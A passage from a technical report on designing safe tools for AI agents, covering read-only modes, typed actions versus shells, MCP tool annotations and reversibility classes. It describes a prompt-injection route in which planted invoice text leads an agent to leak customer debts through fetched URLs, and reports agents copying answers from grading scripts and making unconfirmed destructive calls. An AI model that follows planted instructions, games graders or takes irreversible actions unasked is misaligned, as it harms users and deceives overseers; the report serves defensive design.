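SELECT * INTO invoices_copy FROM invoices;
SELECT archive_old_invoices();
```

Only the first query is clearly a read, and only if `invoices` is an ordinary table. The second uses up an invoice number, and the third creates a new table. The fourth runs whatever code someone stored in the database under that name, so its effect can't be determined from the query text. A list of forbidden words such as `DELETE` wouldn't catch the last three.

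The tool can instead run the query in a *read-only transaction*, in which the database rejects writes. This is stronger because the database checks what the statement does when it executes. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL wrapped each query in such a transaction, but Datadog Security Labs found that this alone did not guarantee read-only access, because the restriction applied only to the transaction and the account could still write. Anthropic has archived the server, yet Datadog still counted 20,000 downloads a week from one package registry.

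*A credential or replica that cannot write.* Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, uses such a credential. According to its release notes, its MCP server runs all SQL as a database user without write permission when the read-only flag is set. The database then refuses writes however the agent phrases them, with one exception. PostgreSQL lets a stored function run with its owner's permissions, so a read-only user who may call such a function can change data through it. A read-only replica, a copy that only receives changes from the main database, prevents such changes to its own data, but that data may be slightly out of date.

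A strongly enforced read-only mode can still cover only some of the tools. According to an earlier version of Supabase's instructions, the read-only flag applied to the database tools but not to others such as `create_project`, so an agent in "read-only mode" could still create a new project. The provider has to state which tools and data the mode covers. A read-only credential for live customer data still exposes that data.

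### Three hard cases

Suppose `get_message` returns an email and clears its "unread" flag. Under the HTTP definition, the agent might not be responsible for the change, since it asked only for the text. But `list_unread` now returns a different result, which breaks Meyer's rule, and the bookkeeper may miss a customer's complaint because it no longer looks new. The flag belongs inside the boundary of state that a read must not change, because people act on it. The provider should make `get_message` leave the flag unchanged and offer a separate `mark_as_read`. IMAP, a protocol for fetching email, already lets programs retrieve a message with or without marking it as read.

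A tool can usually write to an audit log and still count as read-only. ploeh blog's *Applications and their side effects* (2015) describes fields in which the law requires a record of every question someone asks of a system. If those records counted as state changes, no operation in such a system could be read-only. They don't count as long as nothing the caller relies on depends on them. If an account locked after 100 recorded lookups, for example, the records would count as state changes.

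A query that charges the caller is a state-changing operation, even if it changes no records. For example, a credit-check tool might charge the company $5 per call, so an agent that treats it as a free lookup and repeats it 2,000 times overnight spends $10,000. Each charge changes the caller's balance, which another query can detect. Roy Fielding (2002), one of HTTP's principal authors, wrote that if a GET causes a loss of property, the implementation is at fault and not the user, and that money counts as property. Following an advertising link is different because the advertiser pays the charge, under its own agreement, and not the person who follows the link.

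A web request can leak private data through its address. For example, an agent might fetch a page at an address ending in `?q=Acme+owes+40000`. The request changes nothing on the receiving site except perhaps its log, and the definition of a read deliberately excludes log changes. The request therefore counts as a read, even though whoever runs the site can see any private data logged.

This happens without agents or attackers too. *The Silent Spill* (2026) examined about 6.1 million web addresses from public scanning services, paste sites and archives, and found 12,331 potential exposures of login, financial, personal or document data. In June 2026, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) provided a partial remedy by defining a safe method that sends the query in the request body. Developers who wanted to keep search terms out of addresses had previously used POST, which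 other software must assume changes state (InfoQ, 2026). QUERY keeps the terms out of ordinary access logs, but the receiving site still gets them.

### Harm through disclosure

A read can do damage without changing anything, because the agent may pass on what it learns. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* says the real threat is prompt injection, in which planted instructions trick the agent into revealing information it shouldn't. It says most people worry instead about a model deleting or modifying their data, which read-only mode addresses. The company adds that no customer had reported a leak through its MCP server.

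Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the three capabilities that make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A read-only session can have all three. For example, an agent might have `get_invoice` and a web-fetching tool, both of which would pass as read-only. If it read an invoice on which a customer had planted instructions, it could look up other customers' debts and put them in the address of a page it fetches.

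Waghmare and Sufi measured how much a read/write split misses. In their recorded runs under attack, they linked 29 successful attacks to a particular tool call. Requiring a person's approval before every write would have paused 18 of those calls. Once a session had read some data, a second policy also required approval for any call that could send data out, unless every destination was on an approved list. This policy would have paused all 29 calls, and the additional 11 depended on treating web fetches as possible disclosures. In the runs without attacks, it added only nine approval requests to the original 1,895. The recordings come from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the replay can't show whether the person would have refused.

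It therefore makes sense to treat sending data out as a separate effect, even when the tool's purpose is to fetch something. Aldecoa lists "transmit" alongside create, update and delete, and classifies it as irreversible. Under that scheme, if the agent can freely choose the URL, `fetch_url` belongs with the tools that send email.

The invoice service's developer can't know whether an agent calling `get_invoice` also has a web browser, so they can't judge how risky the read is. They can limit the damage by leaving bank details out of the results and restricting each credential to the customers whose invoices the agent needs. The agent builder can see all the agent's tools and has to control where data may go. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends network controls or sandboxing for this, since a flag on a tool can't block an outgoing request.

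## Narrow typed actions, shells and code execution

Some tools can change far more data than the task requires. A mistaken call to `run_sql`, which takes any database statement as text, can empty the orders table, whereas one to `refund_order` refunds a single wrong order.

### What makes an action narrow

Every tool has a set of effects that some accepted call could produce. For a tool *t* that accepts the arguments *A*, in a service with the states *S*, that set is

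*E*(*t*) = { the change from *s* to *t*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *S*, *a* ∈ *A* }.

An action is narrow if this set is small enough to describe in a sentence. It is typed if the service checks each argument against a declared kind of value, such as an order identifier or one of four allowed reasons. A typed action can still be broad. In its guidance on tool design, IBM contrasts `create_purchase_order(vendor_id, items, delivery_date)` with `odata_create(entity_set, payload)`, which also declares its arguments but can create any kind of record. A narrow action can also be harmful, as `delete_all_invoices()` is, even though it takes no arguments and has only one effect.

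General interfaces differ in what limits them:

| Interface | What the caller supplies | What one call can affect |
|---|---|---|
| `refund_order(order_id, reason)` | An identifier and a listed reason | One order |
| Generic GraphQL endpoint | A request composed from the operations that a service publishes | Anything those operations cover, with several in one request |
| Raw SQL | Any database statement | Everything the database account may change |
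| Shell | Any command | Every file, program and network service within the account's reach |
| Code execution | A program | Whatever the surrounding environment exposes to the program |

A credential with fewer permissions shrinks the last column in every row.

### One refund, two tools

Suppose a customer has accidentally placed the same $40 order twice and the agent should refund the second one. The typed tool could have this schema:

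```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund one paid order in full.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ord_[a-z0-9]{10}$" },
      "reason": { "enum": ["duplicate", "damaged", "not_delivered", "returned"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

With `run_sql`, the agent might write this instead:

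```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded', refunded_cents = 40
WHERE customer_id = 311;
```

The database will accept this statement despite its three mistakes. The statement marks all of the customer's orders as refunded and records 40 cents instead of $40. It also changes only the company's records, so the payment processor never receives an instruction and the customer never gets the money.

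| Mistake | `run_sql` | `refund_order` | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding many orders in one call | Possible | Impossible | Single-item scope |
| Refunding the wrong amount | Possible | Impossible | The service reads the amount from the payment |
| Recording a refund without paying it | Possible | Impossible | The tool's code does both |
| Altering or dropping another table | Possible | Impossible | The operation is fixed |
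| Giving an invented reason | Possible | Refused | Enumeration |
| Refunding an unpaid order | Possible | Refused | The service checks the order's status |
| Refunding the wrong paid order | Possible | Possible | Nothing |
| Choosing the wrong listed reason | Possible | Possible | Nothing |

Database permissions and constraints can close some of the gaps in the `run_sql` column, but someone has to set them up for each table.

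If the company allows partial refunds, the tool also needs a bounded amount parameter. The schema can set a fixed maximum, but the service has to check every call against the amount not yet refunded on that order. Random order identifiers are safer than consecutive numbers, because one wrong digit in a consecutive number usually matches another customer's order, while a mistyped random identifier almost always matches nothing and the call fails harmlessly.

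An action can also depend on state that isn't in its arguments. IBM warns against pairs such as `set_active_project(project_id)` followed by `archive_current_project()`. If another agent changes the active project between the two calls, the second call archives the wrong one. Leaving out an argument is safe when application code fixes the value for the whole session, as in OpenAI's `submit_refund()` example, but not when an earlier tool call can change it.

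Strict arguments also cause failures. Bui (2026) reports in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* that an edit tool requiring an exact match with the old text causes most agent errors in practice, because models get small details such as indentation wrong. OpenDev, the open-source coding agent described in the paper, therefore tries progressively looser matches. That works for whitespace, where the intended text is usually obvious, but a refund tool that accepted the closest order identifier would refund the wrong order instead of harmlessly refusing the request.

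### The case for narrow actions

Narrow actions make some errors impossible to express in a call, so nobody has to detect them. This holds for any model, so the argument passes the replace-the-caller test. How much narrow actions help depends on which errors agents would otherwise make. A model that never forgets a `WHERE` clause gains little from a tool that doesn't need one. Whether or not the tool needs a `WHERE` clause, a model can still choose the wrong one of two similar orders.

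A service can check typed arguments before it acts, for example by looking up an order and comparing its status with a rule. Checking a shell command requires predicting what the command will do, and no program can do that correctly for every possible command. Builders therefore match the command's text instead. Zup's coding agent lets administrators block particular commands through a configuration file, according to Pinto and colleagues, and OpenDev compares commands with a list of dangerous patterns. Like lists of forbidden SQL words, these lists miss other ways of doing the same thing, since a short Python program can delete the same files as a blocked `rm` command.

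Narrow actions also make approvals and logs easier to read. A bookkeeper can quickly judge "refund this $40 order as a duplicate". Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, recorded what agents write when given bash, a common shell. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the median call was 12 lines long, and about two-thirds of calls contained a loop, a condition or a similar construct. Few people could review a stream of such scripts carefully. An auditor who later wants to find every refund an agent made would have the same problem.

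Engineers who build agents tend to support the argument, though they rarely measure it. Pinto and colleagues found that refining tools' descriptions, parameters and errors improved reliability more consistently than changing prompts alone, but they give no error rates. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of giving 158 typed tools to agents that otherwise operated a computer by clicking and typing. With the tools, OpenAI's o3 completed 20.4% of tasks within 15 steps, up from 8.3%, while Claude 4 Sonnet improved only from 40.1% to 43.3% within 50 steps. These figures are for 2025 models and measure task completion, not whether the tools prevented damage.

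### Removing tools or blocking them

A builder who doesn't want an agent to delete files can leave the deletion tool out of the schema, or include it and refuse the calls. Bui recommends leaving it out, with the advice to "make unsafe tools invisible, not blocked". If a dangerous tool is in the schema, the model can try to call it, generate arguments for an exception and test the permission check for gaps.

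In an early version of OpenDev, the agent switched itself into a restricted planning mode and sometimes failed to switch back, which left it without write access until someone intervened. OpenDev now gives planning to a separate agent that has only read-only tools, apart from one for saving its plan to a scratch file, so the main agent no longer has to switch modes.

Bui argues for this principle from experience and reports no test of it. Leaving a tool out of the schema is also weaker than making it unavailable. To save space, OpenDev omits the schemas of external MCP tools until the agent needs them, but the agent can still call one by its full name without having seen its schema. Omitting a schema reliably prevents the agent from calling a tool only if the harness also rejects calls to tools it did not offer. Even then, another program with the same credential can make the call unless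 the service refuses it.

An advantage of blocking a call over removing the tool is that the service can return instructions for what to do instead. An agent without the tool gets no explanation and may look for another route. Blocking is also necessary when the rule depends on the record. If agents may delete drafts but not sent invoices, they need a deletion tool, and the service has to refuse calls to delete sent invoices.

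### The case for general interfaces

In 2024, CodeAct had models write executable code instead of structured tool calls. On tasks that needed several tools, this achieved up to 20% higher success with 30% fewer turns, according to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026). SWE-agent, also from 2024, instead gave models specialized commands for viewing, searching and editing code, because its developers found that models fixed more bugs with them than with an ordinary shell. By 2025 the SWE-agent team had also released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash.

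One reason for the change is that code can combine operations. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales record. With direct calls, the model must read the transcript and write it out again as an argument. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model may make copying mistakes. A program passes the text from one function to the next unchanged, so a general interface avoids some errors that narrow tools allow.

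Anthropic's API offers programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that calls the builder's tools. In Anthropic's tests, adding this to basic search tools raised performance by an average of 11% on two research benchmarks and cut input tokens by 24%, according to its *Programmatic tool calling* documentation.

Another argument is that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls. Varda and Pai, in the Cloudflare post *Code Mode*, point out that models have been trained on code from millions of real projects, while their examples of tool calls come mostly from purpose-built training sets. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reports that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs more effective.

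Patel and colleagues compared ordinary tool calls with Python programs that called the same functions, using 14 models. Eleven models did at least as well with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%, but the older GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, largely because it wrote the characters `\n` where its programs needed line breaks. The functions just echoed their arguments, so the test measured only whether models made the right calls.

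Typed tools also take up context. Carey, in a later Cloudflare post also titled *Code Mode*, calculates that describing Cloudflare's more than 2,500 API endpoints as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare's server instead offers two tools, `search` and `execute`, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. But builders can save much of this context and keep typed tools. OpenDev's external tool schemas filled up to 40% of the context before the user's first message, and loading them only on demand reduced that to under 5%. Carey objects that loading tools on demand requires a search function that someone has to maintain, and that every matching tool still uses tokens.

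Finally, somebody has to write and update those tools. Cloudflare began with separate MCP servers for individual products, but Carey says no hand-maintained collection could keep up with the API. With `search` and `execute`, agents can use a new endpoint as soon as Cloudflare adds it. That saves work, but agents can also reach a new destructive endpoint before anyone has considered whether to allow it.

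### Where the shell's advantage comes from

Mak and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, made the most direct comparison by giving Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks with different interfaces. Of these tasks, 174 came from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, and 480 came from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. The scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

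| Interface | TheAgentCompany: Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 / GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools, called directly | 44.9% / 45.3% | 41.1% / 39.8% |
| Programs that can only call typed tools | 52.9% / 45.1% | 40.1% / 37.8% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% / 66.3% | 47.2% / 45.5% |
| Shell only | 69.4% / 67.1% | 48.5% / 44.6% |

The shell alone also used between 19% and 72% fewer tokens than typed tools called directly.

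Much of the shell's advantage probably came from what it could reach rather than from combining operations in code. Programs restricted to typed tools could also combine operations, but they did not close most of the gap. On average they gained only 3.5 percentage points over direct calls on TheAgentCompany and nothing detectable on APEX-Agents. The 60 typed tools written for TheAgentCompany covered the operations relevant to the tasks but not every endpoint available from the shell. Failed programs may also explain part of the gap, since only 65.2% of the restricted programs on TheAgentCompany ran successfully, compared with 92.1% of shell calls.

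The results provide less evidence about narrow actions than about typed ones, because most applications on APEX-Agents had a single broad tool, such as `mail`, that took the specific action as an argument.

The shell's broader access also let agents cheat. During development, agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files behind simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the runs they reported. They did not measure damage, so we can't tell from the scores how often an agent with a shell would delete the wrong records.

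Adding a shell to a set of narrow tools removes most of their protection, because the agent can use the shell to do most of what those tools don't allow.

Mak and colleagues recommend giving an agent a shell when the builder can isolate the code it runs, and restricting its programs to typed tools when security policy requires a fixed set of actions. An invoice service could do both. It could copy records into an isolated workspace where the agent can analyze them with any code, so that a mistaken command there would damage only the copy, and accept changes to the live accounts only through narrow actions.

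### Running generated code with only typed functions

Varda and Pai's version of Code Mode combines the two approaches. Cloudflare's software converts the schemas of the connected MCP tools into TypeScript functions and shows the model their definitions. The model gets one tool, which runs a program in a sandbox with no internet access. The program can affect the outside world only by calling those functions. Each call goes back to the harness, which adds the credential and forwards the call to the right server.

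This preserves the limits on each action, because the program can affect anything outside it only through typed calls, and the service can check every one. The program never holds the credential, so it can't leak it. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* nevertheless warns that sandboxing code doesn't replace authorization. It tells providers to enforce permissions and any required approvals in the code that handles each call, before the call takes effect.

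When an agent acts by writing a program, it loses the chance to reconsider between calls. A model that deletes invoices through direct calls reads each result before continuing, and may notice that the third invoice belongs to someone else. A program keeps deleting unless the model wrote a check for that case in advance. If the program crashes partway through, the changes it has already made may remain.

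Agent builders can also lose the distinction between reads and writes in their own harness. Cloudflare sells portals that put several MCP servers behind one address, and *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) says Code Mode is on by default in them. Code Mode replaces all the tools the agent sees with one called `code`. As with the combined `manage_files` tool, the harness can then only ask a person to approve every call or none, so the system that runs the agent-written code has to apply separate rules for reads and writes. Cloudflare's runtime can do this because it intercepts each call and applies rules for approval, logging and rollback before carrying it out.

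Anthropic's version lets the builder block generated code from calling some tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, a program can call a tool only if the `allowed_callers` field in the tool's definition permits it. A builder could let programs call `list_invoices` but reserve `delete_invoice` for direct calls, which the harness can block individually. This would keep much of the measured benefit, because that benefit came from search tasks. But it protects only agents whose builders set them up this way, and the invoice service can't make them do so.

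The name of a technique doesn't show how much the code can access. Carey's `execute` tool also runs programs in a sandbox, but it gives them a general request function that accepts any method and address in Cloudflare's API. Its limits therefore come from the permissions the user grants when connecting, not from narrow functions. The term "programmatic tool calling" also covers different setups. Mak and colleagues ran the programs in an environment without a shell, whereas Patel and colleagues ran theirs in an ordinary shell process. Builders also have to run and monitor the sandbox, work that Anthropic says direct tool calls avoid.

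### One safe deletion, a thousand times

Suppose the invoice service offers `delete_draft(id)`, which deletes one draft and refuses anything else. A bookkeeper asks an agent to delete the drafts for Acme, and the agent writes this program:

```javascript
const drafts = await invoices.list_drafts();
for (const draft of drafts) {
  await invoices.delete_draft({ id: draft.id });
}
```

The program never filters by customer, so if the company has a thousand drafts, it deletes all of them, and every call passes every check. Limiting each call to one item doesn't prevent this, because the damage comes from many calls together.

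Models that have to write out each call separately may fail when they need to make many, but providers can't rely on that. Patel and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many calls in a single response. It made all the required calls in every test with up to 70, but in no test with 100. It made all 100 when it wrote a program instead, and GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 even without one.

The service therefore has to count deletions across calls. A limit of 20 an hour would only slow the program, which would still finish in about 50 hours. A fixed allowance works better, such as 25 deletions before a person has to renew it. The service should count by customer account, not by connection, or an agent could get a new allowance by reconnecting.

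Some bulk deletions are legitimate, and a broader tool can handle them more safely than a loop of `delete_draft` calls. `delete_drafts(customer_id, expected_count)` can delete more in one call, but it requires a customer, which the faulty program left out, and the service can refuse the whole deletion if the count doesn't match. The service can also ask a person to approve the whole deletion once, whereas requiring approval for each `delete_draft` call would produce a thousand prompts. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* lists bulk data operations among the common uses for approval. The single-item tool still needs its allowance, or an agent that fails the count check can go back to deleting drafts one at a time.

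## Declaring irreversibility in the tool schema

A harness that requires human approval for bulk deletions but not for lookups has to distinguish between them without access to either tool's code. Providers can help by adding annotations, which are flags in the tool schema that declare how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol has four such flags, but none of them declares that an effect is irreversible.

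### The four hints

According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), Anthropic's Basil Hosmer wrote the proposal that brought annotations into MCP in March 2025. All four flags are optional true-or-false values. The definitions below come from the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* reference page, and the client responses come from its blog.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value a client assumes if it is missing | What a client can do |
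|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (if false, it only adds) | True | Show a warning first if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as a web search does | True | Treat the output as untrusted if true |

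`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that change something. `openWorldHint` still matters after the call, because a web page the tool returns may contain planted instructions.

By default, a tool without annotations is treated as destructive. If the invoice service's developer forgets to annotate `list_invoices`, a client that follows the defaults may ask the bookkeeper for confirmation before every lookup, which wastes time but loses no data. But clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults, so some may run an unannotated `delete_invoice` without asking.

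### Destructive, irreversible and non-idempotent

A destructive operation removes or overwrites existing data. An operation is irreversible if the caller can't restore the earlier state with the authority it already has, and non-idempotent if repeating it with the same arguments has a further effect. These properties are independent, so there are eight combinations. Suppose the invoice service saves old versions of edited invoices and lets agents restore them, but keeps no copy of a deleted one. It could then offer a tool of each kind:

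| | A repeat has no further effect | A repeat has a further effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds, reversible | `add_tag` labels an invoice | `create_draft` makes another draft |
| Only adds, irreversible | `publish_price_list` makes a list public | `email_invoice` emails the customer |
| Destructive, reversible | `set_due_date` replaces the date | `apply_discount` takes 10% off the current total |
| Destructive, irreversible | `delete_invoice` erases an invoice | `delete_oldest_backup` erases one more backup |

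The hints fit `email_invoice` particularly badly. An email destroys nothing, so under MCP's definition the provider should set `destructiveHint` to false. A client that warns only about destructive tools will then send the email without a warning. The provider can set `openWorldHint` to true, but MCP's suggested response to that hint is to distrust the tool's output. A cautious provider could omit `destructiveHint`, because a client that follows the defaults will then assume it is true.

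With `set_due_date`, the hint instead makes the client show an unnecessary warning. The tool is destructive because it overwrites the old date, but the agent could restore that date in one step.

Idempotence only determines whether a retry is safe. If the reply to `delete_invoice` is lost, the agent can repeat the call without doing further damage, but the invoice is still permanently deleted. In MCP's original documentation, *Add documentation for tool annotations* (2025), the example tool `delete_file` is likewise both destructive and idempotent. The agent can undo `apply_discount`, but an accidental retry turns a 10% discount into 19%.

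### The current specification and the proposals

MCP's July 2026 revision did not change the four hints. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists more than two dozen changes, and none adds a flag for a tool's behavior. WebMCP, a separate interface for tools in web browsers, has flags for read-only tools and untrusted output, according to Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*.

A Model Context Protocol interest group, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, reviews proposals for new tool annotations but can only make recommendations. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists four drafts for the group to review, covering annotations for individual calls, the trust and sensitivity of data, a comprehensive set of tool annotations, and model preferences for tools. The group's open questions include whether annotations should be allowed to change between calls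 and whether a tool's results should also carry them.

Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early version of the comprehensive set because it wasn't clear how the new flags would change a client's behavior. An irreversibility flag would have a clear effect. A bookkeeper might let an agent delete drafts unattended because the service keeps them for 30 days, and the client could still ask for confirmation before any call that nobody can undo.

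Meanwhile, a provider can declare irreversibility in `_meta`, a field in the tool schema that accepts custom keys. For `email_invoice`, leaving out the arguments, this might look as follows:

```json
{
  "name": "email_invoice",
  "description": "Email an invoice to its customer. Nobody can recall the email.",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
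  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/recovery": {
      "reversible": false,
      "compensating_tool": "email_correction"
    }
  }
}
```

An agent builder who knows about the custom key can write a harness that acts on it, but off-the-shelf clients will ignore it. The Model Context Protocol recommends using custom fields like this to try out an idea in production before proposing it as a standard annotation.

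### Hints from untrusted servers

While reviewing Hosmer's proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

The pessimistic defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client that follows them already assumes the worst about an unannotated tool, so a hint can only make it less careful. Setting `destructiveHint` to true tells the client nothing new, but setting `readOnlyHint` to true may let the tool run without a prompt. A dishonest provider would therefore want to fake the same values that change the client's behavior.

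The Model Context Protocol specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them, so a company's client can act on hints from the company's own servers and disregard those from a server that an employee found online. In practice, most clients treat installation of a server as a sign of trust and don't distinguish any further, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

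Even an honest provider can make mistakes. The invoice service's developers might change `update_invoice` so that it also emails the customer, and forget to update the flags. Every client that trusts the service would then act on a false description.

The blog distinguishes hints, which inform a decision and should still be useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which enforce something. A safeguard that works only when the flag is accurate belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

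A provider can still connect the two. The invoice service, for example, could run every tool that has `readOnlyHint` set to true under a database account that cannot write. If a developer then mislabeled a deletion tool as read-only, the database would reject the deletion, so the call would fail and the invoice would be kept. Clients couldn't verify from outside that the provider had set this up.

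### Effects that depend on the arguments

A provider sets each flag once for the whole tool, but a tool's effect can depend on its arguments. The `manage_files` tool from the discussion of reads and writes can list a directory or delete a file. Its provider has to flag it as destructive, so a client that follows the flag shows a warning even when the tool only lists a directory.

Morrow, posting on GitHub as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposed a remedy called tool resolution. Before a call, the client would send the server a `tools/resolve` request containing the tool's name and the intended arguments. The server would return the tool's definition with annotations that fit that particular call:

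```text
tools/resolve: manage_files, action = "read"
    readOnlyHint: true, destructiveHint: false

tools/resolve: manage_files, action = "delete"
    readOnlyHint: false, destructiveHint: true
```

The client could then read the file without prompting the user and ask for confirmation before the deletion. The ordinary flags would still describe the worst case for clients that don't support the extra step.

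For `manage_files`, a provider can get the same result today by splitting the tool. Resolution would help more when the effect isn't clear from the arguments. For example, `update_invoice` might change a draft without notifying anyone, but email the customer a corrected copy if the invoice has already been sent. The two calls look alike to the client, but the service can check the invoice's status before it answers.

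That answer can become outdated if a colleague sends the invoice just before the agent's update arrives, so the service still has to check the status when it carries out the call. The answer also comes from the same server as the ordinary flags, so the client has no more reason to trust it than to trust the flags.

The server's answer repeats the definition of the tool's arguments, and Connor Peet of Microsoft, reviewing the proposal, asked what a client should do if the new definition no longer allowed the arguments it had just sent. Peet also asked whether providers should declare support for each tool separately, since they might not want to implement resolution for all of them. The proposal gained a sponsor in January 2026 but was still a draft in the April charter and was not included in the July revision.

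### What providers declare

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how providers use the four hints. On July 27, 2026, Trofimov and Novikov downloaded the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They requested the tool list of each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The census leaves out servers that people run on their own machines. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so they measured what the schemas declare without testing whether it is true.

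One publisher, Pipeworx, distorts the totals. It supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one of them.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Applicable `destructiveHint`, whether true or false | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Providers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but most of those are also flagged as read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a `destructiveHint` that applies, and about a quarter of those, roughly 3,000, are marked as destructive.

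The actual share of destructive tools could be much higher than 3.1%, because many tools have no hints. A client that follows the defaults has to treat all of those as destructive, so it can't distinguish a tool that deletes accounts from one that adds a comment. Developers also had few annotated examples to copy. MCP's own example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when a change by olaservo (2026), *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, took effect.

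Even together, the four hints omit information a client needs for recovery. Trofimov and Novikov describe eight ways an agent's external effects can go wrong, such as duplicate payments, and note that no hint identifies a compensating action or a way to check whether an earlier call succeeded.

### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose declaring recoverability directly, using five Reversibility Classes:

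| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
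| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

A call belongs in R1 only if the full earlier state is on record, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. `email_invoice` is therefore in R4, even if the agent can delete the message from its own outbox. An agent builder can move a private file edit into R1 by saving a copy first, but if the save fails, the call returns to its original class.

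Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0 (no effect) and 115 in R4 (irreversible), so they rated more than half of the 203 tools with any effect as irreversible.

They then tested how much of this a client could work out from the hints. They assigned tools flagged as read-only to R0 and all other open-world tools to R4. The remaining tools went to R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 (24.5%) got a different class from the one in the registry. The hints gave a more cautious class for 85 of these and a less cautious one for 33. Some differences were inevitable, because no combination of hints maps to R2.

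If a client required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether it prompts for 61 tools. It would add prompts for 41 tools listed in the registry as restorable or harmless, and remove them for 20 others, including ten that are flagged read-only but listed in the registry as irreversible.

These figures don't establish which source is right, because the registry's own ratings are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance, and Sufi later rated 148 of a sample of 150 tools. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The review wasn't independent, since Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

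The registry listed 31 of the sampled tools as R1, but Sufi classified only two that way in his review. R1 matters most for an agent's freedom because it is the only class where the policy lets an agent make changes without asking first or having a budget. Some disagreements were about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. In their recovery experiments, the pair also found a case where the documented undo for an R1 tool was incomplete.

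The replay of recorded runs described in the section on reads and writes also tested whether the classes would reduce approval prompts, and they did not. In the runs without attacks, the full system would have produced slightly more prompts than a policy of requiring approval for every write. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have cut the prompts from about 1,900 to 1,087, but it would have paused only nine of the 29 traceable attack actions. Saving copies of files before appending to them, so that those edits counted as R1, removed only one prompt from the runs without attacks.

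### Whether models heed the flags

A client can act on a flag that the model never sees. According to MCP's original documentation, annotations provide information for the user interface "without affecting model context". *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that the flags often don't reach the model.

EffectWorld is a simulated environment in which every tool declares whether it computes, reads, writes or destroys, and whether it is idempotent. Its "destructive" label includes sending an email, because nobody can take it back, so the label is closer to "irreversible" than MCP's is. A program replays each run and checks these declarations to find violations, such as a destructive call that the user hadn't confirmed.

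The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its system prompt required confirmation before any irreversible action, but the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on examples of correct behavior, it made no such calls in the same tasks.

The improvement didn't carry over to tools that were absent from the training. Kovalenko and Redchych gave the models 547 tasks in an online shop and counted payments, cancellations and refunds that the user hadn't confirmed:

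| Model | Unconfirmed calls in the shop |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7 |
| Trained without seeing the flags | 24 |
| Trained with the flags in the tool descriptions | 19 |

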